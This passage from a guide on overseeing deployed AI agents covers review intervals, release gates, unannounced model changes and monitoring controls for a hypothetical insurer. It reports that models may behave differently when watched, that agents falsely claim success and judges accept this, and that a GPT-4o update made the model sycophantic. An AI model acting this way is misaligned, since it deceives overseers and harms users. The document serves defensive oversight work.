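Finally, reviewers need a definition of an error so that they can recognise one. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. If every disagreement counted as an error and the true rate were 4%, the chance of finding no errors in the first 100 cases would be less than 2%. But a disagreement may mean only that two competent clinicians would choose different treatments. The State of Utah, presenting early data from Doctronic's pilot, noted that clinicians agreed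 with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that most disagreements carried a mild risk. Nolla's clean-record limits are therefore more useful for a narrower kind of error, such as a prescription that a physician would have refused to issue.

Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250 requests to pass the first stage, and at most nine in 1,000 to pass the second. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage by luck, but almost no chance of passing the second. Nine disagreements in 1,000 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

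The campaign group Public Citizen objects to this kind of design. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), written in May before Nolla's pilot began, warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" once the first cases are over. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the later samples. Suppose a physician reads 20 random prescriptions a week and the error rate rises to 1%. The physician would have an 18% chance of seeing an error in any one week, so the first would turn up after five or six weeks on average. With 60 prescriptions a week, it would take a little over two weeks. A deployer that plans to relax its reviews should do this calculation first, because too small a sample will reveal a deterioration only after many more people have received wrong prescriptions.

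### When to lengthen an interval and when to shorten it

The rule of three and the inspection formula together give a cautious way to lengthen intervals. The deployer uses the highest fault rate that the record supports, 3/m, as its value of L and recalculates T after each review. For the refund agent, this gives:

| Months without a fault | Highest fault rate supported, per month | Interval |
|---|---|---|
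| 1 | 3 | 12 days |
| 3 | 1 | 3 weeks |
| 12 | 0.25 | 6 weeks |
| 48 | 0.06 | 12 weeks |

The deployer needs a clean record four times as long to double the interval. A year of good behaviour is little evidence about faults that occur every few months, though a team with that record may find this requirement slow. The team should also make sure that its reviews can find faults, because a weak review easily produces a clean record.

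Finding a fault shortens the interval under the same rule. One fault in twelve months raises the highest supported rate from 0.25 to about 0.4 a month, which cuts the refund agent's interval from 43 days to 34. Two faults cut it to 30 days. If the agent developed three or more faults in three months, the insurer should stop relying on its old estimate, because the chance of that at a rate of 0.25 a month is only about 4%. A rate of one fault a month would suggest a review every three weeks.

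A deployer should also shorten the interval when more is at stake, even if it has found no faults. If the insurer extended the refund agent to a new line of business and the agent's refunds rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a day, each fault would do about four times as much harm, and the interval should halve. A major change to the model or its instructions is a reason to restart the count of clean months. Restarting it for every minor update would keep the claims assistant at its shortest interval indefinitely, so the insurer needs to decide in advance which changes count as major.

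Conditions for lengthening an interval work best if the deployer writes them down before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team under pressure to save money can always find a recent stretch of good weeks. The conditions should include:

- the number of cases or months that the deployer needs without a serious fault
- the definition of an error, with examples
- the maximum interval for the system's tier
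- the size of the random sample that reviewers will continue to check
- the changes that return the system to its shortest interval

Someone other than the system's owner should have to approve a longer interval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment to the proposal, so Nolla cannot relax its safeguards alone. Inside a company, the risk team can approve longer intervals. Shortening an interval should not need approval, because an unnecessary review costs the insurer £5,000, while an undetected fault in the refund agent costs £20,000 a month.

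### Where the calculation breaks down

A new system has no record from which to estimate L. The deployer can start with the fault rate of a similar system, or with the highest rate it considers plausible, and correct the estimate as evidence arrives. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (Keller, 1974) offers a more formal method for when the probability of failure is unknown, a minimax schedule that minimises the worst possible expected cost. This schedule is cautious by design and can lead to more inspections than the system turns out to need.

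Harm can be harder to estimate than the fault rate, especially when it involves health or privacy rather than money. The US Federal Railroad Administration has developed a method for fleets of equipment that doesn't require an estimate of harm. It sets the interval so that, with a chosen level of confidence, no more than a certain percentage of the units in service are faulty at any time. The method assumes that all units fail randomly at the same rate and that inspectors check them group by group.

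A company with many similar agents could do the same. Suppose it runs 500, each with a 1% chance of developing a fault in any month, and wants no more than 2% of them to be faulty at once. If it staggers the reviews, the average share of faulty agents is about LT/2, so reviewing each agent every four months would keep that average at 2%. The share would still exceed 2% by chance about four times in ten. To stay within the limit with 95% confidence, the company would have to review each agent about every two and a half months. This approach is of little use to the insurer, which has only four systems, all different.

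Rare catastrophes are a more serious problem. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes a disaster less than once in ten years, a deployer would need to run it for about thirty years without one. If companies pooled their records, a hundred similar agents would accumulate thirty years of experience in under four months. But agents with different tools and permissions are not similar enough for this, and a hundred agents that run on the same model could all fail for the same reason.

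An average also hides the difference between a loss that a company can absorb and one that would destroy it. In the formula, a one in a thousand chance each month of losing £100 million counts the same as a certain loss of £100,000 a month. The insurer could pay £100,000 a month out of its budget but might not survive losing £100 million. It should identify the losses it could not survive and remove the permissions that make them possible, whatever interval the formula gives.

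The formula does not work for faults that reviews cannot detect, because it assumes that a fault missed in one review has the same chance of being found in the next. If reviewers always draw their sample from a log that omits failed payments, they will never find a fault in how the refund agent handles those payments. Rao and colleagues describe a more troubling possibility, citing a warning by Balesni and colleagues that a model could appear cooperative under observation and pursue other goals when it is unlikely to be caught. Workshop attendees asked how to tell whether a model is trying to subvert its own monitoring. Neither the warning nor the question shows how often deployed systems behave this way.

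Suppose the reviewers' usual method cannot detect one in ten of the refund agent's faults. Such a fault would start every forty months on average and, even with daily reviews, would cost £20,000 a month until a customer or an accountant noticed it. To find it, reviewers would need another method, such as comparing the agent's records with the insurer's bank statements.

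## Changes and incidents that call for an immediate review

Review intervals are based on a system's past record. A single change can make that record out of date, and the deployer then needs a triggered review. The time limits below are judgements for a high-tier system such as the refund agent. Reviews of systems that can do little harm can wait longer.

| Trigger | Why it matters | What to re-examine | How soon |
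|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Earlier results describe the old version | The whole test set, old version against new | Before the switch |
| Changed instructions | One sentence can alter thousands of decisions | Cases the edit affects, plus a standard set of past cases | Before release |
| New tool or data source | It adds new actions, or a new way in for hostile text | The worst action now possible; where data can go | Before connecting it |
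| Wider permissions | One error can do more harm | Risk tier, spending limits, human checkpoints | Before granting them |
| New user group | New users may ask for different things | Access rights and a sample of the new group's cases | Before opening access, and again after the first few hundred cases |
| Breached threshold | Monitoring has picked up something unusual | The cases behind the alert, and the threshold itself | The same day |
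| Incident or near miss | The harm may continue, and other systems may share the cause | The cause, everyone affected, similar agents | Contain it at once; start the review within one working day |
| Supplier notice | It may announce a retirement, a security flaw or new terms | Every system that depends on the supplier | Read it within one working day |
| Change in law | A lawful use may become unlawful | Purpose, data, records and review intervals | Assess it within a month; finish before the law applies |

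After an incident, someone should pause the agent or lower its limits, and save the logs, before anyone looks for the cause. Legal reporting deadlines may already be running. A near miss is a fault that someone caught before it did harm, as when a claims handler notices that the claims assistant has misread a cancellation date. It deserves the same review as an incident, because the next handler may be in a hurry and miss the error.

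Each trigger also needs a named person who will hear about it, because a supplier's retirement notice is useless if it goes to an employee who has left.

### How large the review should be

If a change alters what a system is for or what it may do, the deployer should fully reassess the system, with a new inventory entry, new tier scores, a new impact assessment, fresh tests and approval from someone outside the team. Examples include extending the refund agent to another line of insurance and letting the claims assistant send requests without a handler's approval. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that problems arise when safeguards suited to low-risk uses carry over into high-risk ones, often because deployment moves faster than risk assessment.

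A small change, such as a politer closing line in the refund agent's messages, needs only a regression test. The team reruns a standard set of past cases with known answers to check that everything still works. With 200 cases, the test has an 87% chance of revealing a fault that affects one case in 100, but only an 18% chance of revealing one that affects one in 1,000, so it can easily miss rare faults.

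A new model version falls between the two, because the agent's job stays the same but any part of how it does that job may change. It calls for comparing the new version with the old one on the whole test set, then running a limited live trial.

A single overall score can hide a serious fault. Suppose the new version gets 891 of 900 ordinary refunds right, up from 873, but only 88 of 100 mid-year cancellations, down from 98. Overall accuracy rises from 97.1% to 97.9%, while errors on cancellations rise sixfold.

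Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose grouping test cases by type of risk and setting a pass mark for each group. For an assistant that writes software, they suggest that over 95% of database code should pass its tests, all structured data should have the right format, and no code should breach security rules. They tried the approach with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed stable between models, but tasks that required structured data broke more often. One model answered in the wrong programming language. The trial was small, the pass marks were based on intuition, and it is still unclear how many runs are enough.

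### Small changes that add up

Suppose the insurer accepts any weekly update of the claims assistant that lowers accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points. After 52 such updates, accuracy could fall from 98% to below 88% without any update failing the test. To prevent this, the insurer should compare each new version with both the version it replaces and the last one that passed a full reassessment.

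Accuracy tests won't catch every kind of accumulation, so the insurer should also count changes together. A simple rule gives each change points:

- 1 point for an edit to the instructions or a routine supplier update
- 3 points for a new model version, a new data source or a new read-only tool
- 10 points for a new purpose or wider permissions

When a system reaches 10 points, it gets a full reassessment and its count returns to zero. The claims assistant would reach 10 after ten weekly updates, and the refund agent after two new models and four edits to its instructions.

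One person should keep the count for each system, because the engineers who edit the instructions may not know that the supplier changed the model in the same week. That person should also score related edits by their combined effect. Otherwise, a team could split a new permission into several one-point changes. The weights are arbitrary at first. If a fault built up over several small changes, the insurer should lower the limit.

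### Release gates for AI-native products

When a product changes every week, the review has to be part of the release. This can be done with a release gate, a set of tests that a new version must pass before anyone uses it for real work. The insurer could ask the supplier for each new version of the claims assistant a few days early and run both it and the current version on 300 past claim files.

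If the two versions give different answers on 24 files, handlers need to read only those 24 to compare them. Suppose one version is clearly right and the other clearly wrong on 12 of the files. If the versions were equally good, the new one would be wrong on ten or more of the 12 only about 2% of the time, so ten such errors are a good reason to block the release. One serious error by the new version, such as advice to refuse a valid claim, should block it regardless of the total. Handlers should also read some files on which the versions agree, because both may make the same mistake.

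A version that passes then goes through a staged rollout, in which it handles a small share of the work before it handles all of it. Suppose the assistant processes 400 claims a week and the new version starts with 5% of them, or 20 claims. The first week would almost certainly expose a fault that affects one claim in five, but probably not one that affects one in 100. Early stages therefore limit the damage from common faults, but detecting rarer ones takes larger stages or more time.

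Weekly releases leave the insurer little time to review each version. It could adopt every fourth version and take only security fixes in between. It would examine 13 main releases a year instead of 52, though each would contain more changes and other fixes would arrive later. The contract would have to let the insurer hold a version back, and a supplier that runs one version for all its customers may refuse.

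If a release goes wrong, the insurer needs to roll back to the previous version, with its matching instructions and settings. Rolling back does not reverse decisions already made. The insurer should therefore record the version number on every claim so that it can find the affected customers. It should also practise a rollback before it needs one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these safeguards when it released a faulty update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

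OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated evaluations of a new version of its model generally looked good before launch. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

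OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, had an entire section on it. A deployer can check for the same gap, a written rule without a test, by listing its written requirements and finding the test for each one.

The update also shows how small changes can add up. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. One new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also relied partly on such ratings, so it was poorly suited to exposing the problem.

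OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The full rollback started on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours, partly to keep the service stable. The update was in use for up to five days. If the refund agent took as long to roll back, it would make another 2,000 payments during the rollback, so the insurer also needs a way to pause it immediately.

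By 2 May OpenAI was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the measurements looked good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned a trial phase with volunteers for some releases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published that August, reports sycophancy results.

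*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine model suppliers on what they disclose about changes after release. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, but neither it nor any other supplier with a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated version of a model the chatbot was running.

### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer normally has to apply again to make a significant change to an authorised device. It can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. FDA reviews the plan together with the device and, if it approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

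FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- **Modification protocol:** the data, test methods and pass marks for each change, and the procedure for releasing it.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, and the cumulative effect of all of them.

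The manufacturer should test each new version against both the original device and the latest version. If a change fails for a reason the manufacturer cannot resolve, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as any drop in the detection of real emergencies stays within a preset margin. If the retrained model can predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer has to apply again to advertise that ability, because the new claim changes what the device is for.

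An update to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, followed this approach. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the targets set for the original device and perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. Such plans are still uncommon. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one.

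The insurer could write a similar plan for the refund agent. It might allow changes to message wording after a regression test, and a newer model from the same supplier after a full comparison. A higher payment limit, a new tool or a new line of business would need separate approval. Routine changes would no longer wait for a committee, and nobody could lower a pass mark after a disappointing result.

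The idea carries over less well when someone else controls the model. A manufacturer decides when to retrain its own device, but the insurer may not know what its supplier will change next. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses European plans to adopt the same mechanism, points out that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate. Agents are also harder to summarise in one or two measures than a device that detects a single condition. And a manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, whereas the insurer can enforce its plan only if its risk team can block a release.

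FDA has not settled these questions either. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) found no sign by June that the agency had authorised any device based on generative AI. In August FDA published a discussion paper asking how manufacturers can detect and respond to updates in other companies' models, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and the paper is not even draft guidance, according to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

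The EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, unless the provider defined the change in the first assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

### Worked example: a model retires in 60 days

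On Monday 11 January 2027, the refund agent's supplier announces that it will withdraw the agent's model on 12 March. The agent's purpose and permissions will stay the same, so the insurer needs a full comparison of the models and a staged rollout, but not a full reassessment.

On the first day, the agent's owner checks which other systems use the model and which retirement date applies, since the date can depend on where the insurer buys access. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

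| Date | Day | Step | Cases | Continue if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 4 | Choose a replacement, write the pass marks, freeze all other changes to the agent | None | The risk team has signed the pass marks |
| 18–29 January | 7–18 | Replay past refunds with payments switched off | 10,000 past refunds | At most 4 are wrong |
| 18–29 January | 7–18 | Test difficult cases five times each | 100 hostile messages, 100 duplicate requests, 100 mid-year cancellations | No hostile message succeeds; no more errors than the old model in the other groups |
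| 1–10 February | 21–30 | New model handles 5% of refunds; staff check each one before payment | 1,000 | At most 1 is wrong |
| 11–17 February | 31–37 | New model handles 25%; software compares every payment with its order, and staff read 50 a day | 3,500, of which staff read 350 | At most 2 are wrong |
| 18 February | 38 | New model handles all refunds; old model stays ready | 2,000 a day | No stopping condition occurs |
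| 12 March | 60 | Supplier withdraws the old model | | |

The pass mark for the replay allows some errors because the old model also makes them, at a rate of one in 10,000 refunds. If the insurer required a perfect result on 10,000 refunds, it would reject an equally good new model about 63% of the time. If it allowed up to four errors, it would pass that model over 99% of the time, and a model with ten times the error rate only 3% of the time. It would still pass a model with three times the error rate about 80% of the time, which is one reason to continue checking after the replay.

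Running each difficult case five times shows whether the answer varies, but five runs of 100 messages don't count as 500 independent messages. If there are no failures on the 100 hostile messages, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3% on the failure rate for similar messages.

The stopping rule applies from 1 February. The insurer returns to the old model immediately if the new one sends money to the wrong person, exceeds its limit without approval, or makes more errors than allowed for its stage. A new model as good as the old one would have a 0.5% chance of making two errors in the first 1,000 live refunds. A model that got one refund in 100 wrong would make its second error after an average of about 200 refunds, or two days. Checking the 100 refunds a day would take staff a little over three hours, at two minutes each.

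The schedule gives the insurer 22 days in which it can still return to the old model. If no replacement has passed by 26 February, the insurer should prepare a fallback rather than lower the pass marks to meet the deadline. It might buy a few more months of access to the old model through another company. But Abraham and Bucknall found that a model with the same name can behave differently between hosts, partly because of added content filters, so the insurer would have to run a regression test first. Alternatively, staff could approve every payment the new model proposes, which would take about nine people.

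After the switch, the insurer adds three points to the agent's count of changes. It also restarts the count of months without a fault.

### When the supplier gives no notice

Some suppliers change a model without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 access points to models from ten suppliers over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the access points (about 15%). Two suppliers declined to give details when asked, though one said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public, so choosing such a model does not guarantee stability if another company runs it.

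Unannounced changes can be serious. Chishti and colleagues cite research in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of the fall came from extra formatting around the code, but a program that relied on the output would still have failed. They also cite Anthropic's report that routing errors in August 2025 affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

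The simplest precaution is to request a fixed, dated model version instead of a general name that points to the latest one. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. But only five of the nine suppliers that Abraham and Bucknall examined document how to request a fixed version. Even with a fixed version, the supplier may still be able to change its filters, hidden instructions or routing, any of which can alter the results.

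The insurer should therefore test for changes itself. It can do this cheaply by asking the model for a single word or word fragment and recording the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, if the supplier reveals them. A shift in those probabilities suggests that something has changed, but doesn't show whether the change affects refunds. An hourly check with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year, so the insurer should repeat the check before acting on a shift.

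A nightly regression test of 200 refunds, with payments switched off, gives more useful evidence. If all 200 cases stay the same, the test can miss the same fault every night, so the insurer should replace half of them each week. The insurer should check its contract before starting, because six of the nine suppliers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

If the nightly test fails, the insurer should treat the change as a release that skipped its release checks. It should pause the agent or have staff approve every payment, run the full comparison, and examine the refunds made since the last clean test. That means examining about 2,000 refunds if the test catches the fault on the day it appears, but it could mean 60,000 if tests are monthly.

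The insurer can also negotiate for better notice of changes. Abraham and Bucknall propose that suppliers log every change to components such as filters, hidden instructions and routing, update their documentation when behaviour drifts measurably, and repeat their safety evaluations after a large change in ability. Customers could write these duties into their contracts. If the supplier refuses, the insurer should score the system's rate of change as 3, the highest, because it can't know how often the model will change. That would raise the refund agent's average likelihood score from 2.25 to 2.5. The agent is already in the high tier, so the insurer would have to tighten its limits or change supplier.

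## Controls that work between reviews

Even with monthly reviews, an agent runs for weeks without anyone examining its work as a whole. Between reviews, the deployer relies on controls that act while the agent runs, such as alerts and spending limits, and on short tests that staff repeat more often than full reviews.

Much of the practical advice comes from two voluntary documents: IMDA's framework and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a joint guide from the Five Eyes agencies. The guide advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The insurer's refund and infrastructure agents go beyond that limit, so the insurer should treat the guide's controls as a minimum.

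| Control | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of plans and tool calls | The cause of a fault, after the event | Actions in systems that keep no log |
| Alert thresholds | Problems that somebody has defined, such as two payments for one order | Problems that nobody expected |
| Anomaly detection | Unusual patterns that no rule describes | Changes too slow to look unusual |
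| Agents that watch other agents | Errors of meaning, such as a reply that contradicts the refund policy | Faults that span several messages; false reports of success |
| Human checkpoints | A single dangerous action | Errors that look reasonable to a hurried approver |
| Spending and rate limits | Loops and sudden bursts of activity | Steady losses below the limit |
| Expiring access rights | Permissions that an agent no longer needs | Misuse of permissions that it still needs |
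| Adversarial tests | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit | Attacks that the testers did not try |
| Stop and fallback drills | A slow or broken shutdown procedure | The fault that makes a shutdown necessary |

### What to measure

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, which a deployer can use to check for gaps. The table applies these categories to the refund agent. The measures and frequencies are examples, but the difficulties come from the NIST workshops and literature review.

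| Category | Question | Measure for the refund agent | How often | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Payments that match the order and the refund rules | Every payment | Few cases with a known right answer |
| Operational | Is the service steady? | Time-outs, repeated tool calls, cost per refund | Every minute | Logs scattered across systems |
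| Human factors | How well do people and the system work together? | Payments that staff reject; customer feedback | Weekly | Mostly unhappy customers answer surveys |
| Security | Is it open to attack or misuse? | Refused access attempts; changes to permissions | As they happen | A model may behave differently under monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Late refunds; payments without a full record | Daily | Rules change and differ between countries |
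| Large-scale impacts | How does it affect people more widely? | Refusal rates for different groups of customers | Quarterly | Small harms spread over thousands of people |

The first and most basic difficulty is that a deployer can't measure accuracy without ground truth, a reliable record of the right answer in each case. Rao and colleagues cite work by Dolin and colleagues, who found that such records are often late, costly or missing once a system is live. A customer who receives too small a refund may complain within days, but one who receives too much may never mention it, so complaints would give the insurer a misleading picture of the refund agent's errors.

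The insurer can create some ground truth by having staff work out 50 randomly chosen refunds a week without seeing the agent's answers. If they find no errors in one week, the rule of three puts the agent's error rate below about 6%. After 13 weeks without errors, the limit falls to about 0.5%. This estimate is sound but takes weeks to narrow, so the insurer also needs quicker signals.

### Logs of plans and tool calls

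IMDA advises organisations to decide what their logs are for before choosing what to record, and to prioritise high-risk actions such as payments and database changes. For each refund, a useful log would contain the customer's request, the versions of the model and instructions, the agent's plan, every tool call with its result, and any human approval.

The plan shows what the agent set out to do, but IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and what it does. If the refund agent planned to look up an order but its next tool call issued a payment, someone should find out why.

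Logs quickly become too long to read. At six entries per refund, the refund agent would produce 12,000 entries a day, many nearly identical. Reviewers need to be able to search the log by customer, amount and type of action.

Fragmented logs are a harder problem. In one of the Five Eyes guide's scenarios, several agents approve payments or update records together. When something goes wrong, each log shows only part of the process, and nobody can tell which agent caused the error. The insurer would face this problem with its misread cancellation date, because the claims assistant, the policy database and the refund agent keep separate records. If all three recorded the same case number, a reviewer could trace a wrong refund to its source.

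Agents should not be able to change their own logs. The guide recommends giving them no write access and having a person review any request to delete records. The insurer also has to keep logs for longer than the interval between reviews. The scheduling agent is reviewed yearly, so the insurer has to keep its logs for more than twelve months.

### Alerts and anomaly detection

The simplest alert goes off when a measure crosses a fixed threshold. Anomaly detection uses statistics to find behaviour that differs from the usual pattern. With either method, faults generally show up sooner in a narrow measure than in a broad one.

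Suppose a fault makes the refund agent issue 20 duplicate refunds a day. If refunds arrive independently, the daily number of refunds normally varies by about 45 either side of 2,000, so 20 extra would not stand out. But if only about four orders a day normally receive a second refund, for example to correct the first, a rise to 24 would be obvious.

Gradual drift is harder to detect, because a baseline taken from the previous month shifts along with the agent. The insurer should also compare current results with a fixed baseline from the last full review, as with the claims assistant's weekly updates. An alert shows only that something has changed. A storm, for example, could double the number of claims while the assistant worked properly. Rao and colleagues list drift detection as a barrier to monitoring but give no detection rates.

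More measures also mean more false alarms. Suppose the software checks 20 measures every hour and raises an alert when one is more than three standard deviations from its average. If the measures are normally distributed, each check has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm, which adds up to about 1.3 a day. If the software waited for the same measure to breach the limit twice in a row, and successive hours were independent, false alarms would fall to about one every nine months. But waiting would delay alerts about real problems by an hour, during which the refund agent would make 83 more payments.

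Each alert needs a response that the deployer has chosen in advance. One attendee at the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. IMDA recommends three levels of intervention, which the insurer could apply to the refund agent like this:

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Cost per refund rises by 15% | A reviewer looks at it at the next scheduled check |
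| Serious | Three orders receive two payments each within an hour | Software pauses the agent until a person has assessed the problem |
| Catastrophic | The agent sends money to accounts that do not belong to customers | Software shuts the agent down and cancels its access; staff take over |

An unnecessary pause does little harm here, because customers can wait an hour for a refund. Pausing the infrastructure agent halfway through a database change could leave policy records inconsistent, so its pause procedure should complete or reverse the current step first.

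### Agents that watch other agents

Fixed rules cannot detect whether an agent has misunderstood a customer. A second large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, can check the conversation for this. Recent studies suggest that LLM judges find some faults that rules miss, but that deployers should not rely on judges alone.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined the automated checks on a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders in *Catching One in Five*. They generated test conversations with five to nine customer messages each, and human reviewers read the transcripts to establish which faults were real. In one batch, the automated gate caught two of nine recurring faults. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, although the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

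In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes caused the gate to fail a conversation. The judge could score only the agent's grasp of the customer's intent, its brand voice and its personalisation, so 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the cart ended up under "brand voice". The gate ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

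A deployer can look for such a gap by planting a known fault and checking whether an alert reaches a person. But turning every note into an alert would have flagged 57% of the conversations. Human reviewers raised false alarms too. In a third batch, a second round of checking confirmed 85 of the 147 suspected issues they reported.

Judges also tend to accept an agent's claim that it has succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied runs in which agents wrongly reported success. All three judges tested gave higher completion scores to runs in which the agent claimed success than to runs in which it reported failure, regardless of the true outcome. When the best judge and a simpler detector based on the structure of the run could each flag 10% of runs, the judge found 13% of the false successes and the detector found 72%. The detector was also over 3,000 times faster.

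Half of that detector's alarms were false, which implies that about 7% of all the runs were false successes. The share of false alarms would be much higher for a system that rarely fails. If the detector performed equally well on the refund agent's 2,000 daily payments, with one in 10,000 wrong, it would raise about 107 false alarms a day and one genuine alert a week. If the error rate then rose to one in 100, alerts would rise only to about 121 a day, and staff could easily mistake the increase for normal variation.

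Agreement between two automated checks can also mislead. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a rule-based check with an LLM judge on 1,917 records of agents' work. Both assessed whether the evidence the agent had gathered supported its answer. They agreed 77.6% of the time, but both rejected most answers, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

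The paper attributes the difference between the judge and the rule to the judge applying a stricter standard, in which passing the rule was necessary but not sufficient. This does not fit the figures well. The judge accepted 6.4% of answers and the rule accepted 20.9%, but their level of agreement implies that only about 2.5% were accepted by both, so most of the answers the judge accepted had failed the rule. A deployer buying a monitoring product should ask what share of known faults it catches, because a high rate of agreement may mean little.

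Evidence from failed runs also favours a separate monitor. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude analyse 95 failed runs from public collections, in which groups of agents worked together on a task. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The typical fault began 18% of the way through the run and became visible much later, which would have left time to intervene. Wang and colleagues conclude that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught many of the errors.

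However, they did not test such a judge. They also studied only failures, so their results do not show how often it would raise false alarms on successful runs.

The insurer should use fixed rules wherever it can check the outcome directly, for example by comparing each refund with its order and the bank's record. An LLM judge can then read a sample of conversations for problems the rules don't cover. The judge should preferably run on a different model from the agent, because two copies of one model may make the same mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' own reports with system logs.

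### Human checkpoints

IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything above a limit the user has set. Unusual behaviour might be a delivery agent choosing a route twice as long as the median. IMDA counts payments as irreversible, so the insurer accepts some risk by letting the refund agent make small payments without approval.

The Five Eyes guide says that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when the system needs approval. Software should enforce these approval checkpoints. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default if the approver is unreachable.

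Approval rules can vary by action. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent and one of IMDA's case studies, can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can last for a project. CodeBuddy can request approval again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

An approval request should be short and make the risk clear. An engineer can judge "overwrite 41,000 policy records; last backup 02:00" more easily than a page of code. For the riskiest actions, IMDA suggests that approvers also write down their reasons. The insurer should regularly attempt a forbidden action on a test copy of the database to confirm that the checkpoint still blocks it. This test does not check whether tired approvers read the requests properly.

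### Limits on spending, speed and access

A spending or rate limit works without anyone having to understand the fault, but how quickly it works depends on the period it covers. Suppose the insurer's refund agent normally pays out £66,000 a day, or £2,750 an hour, in refunds averaging £33. If it started paying ten times as fast, a daily limit of £80,000 would take almost three hours to stop it, while an hourly limit of £5,000 would take about 11 minutes. Neither would catch a few wrong refunds a day, so the insurer also needs a limit per customer.

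A limit can be part of the agent's access rights. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that covers only that month. It specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Without a new credential, the agent cannot pay anyone the following month.

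The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents the fewest permissions they need, issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them, and rechecking authority at each request. In one of their scenarios, the system checks a customer support agent's permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who compromises one component can keep using those permissions. They also recommend regularly checking running agents against a list of approved agents and denying access to any that are not on it.

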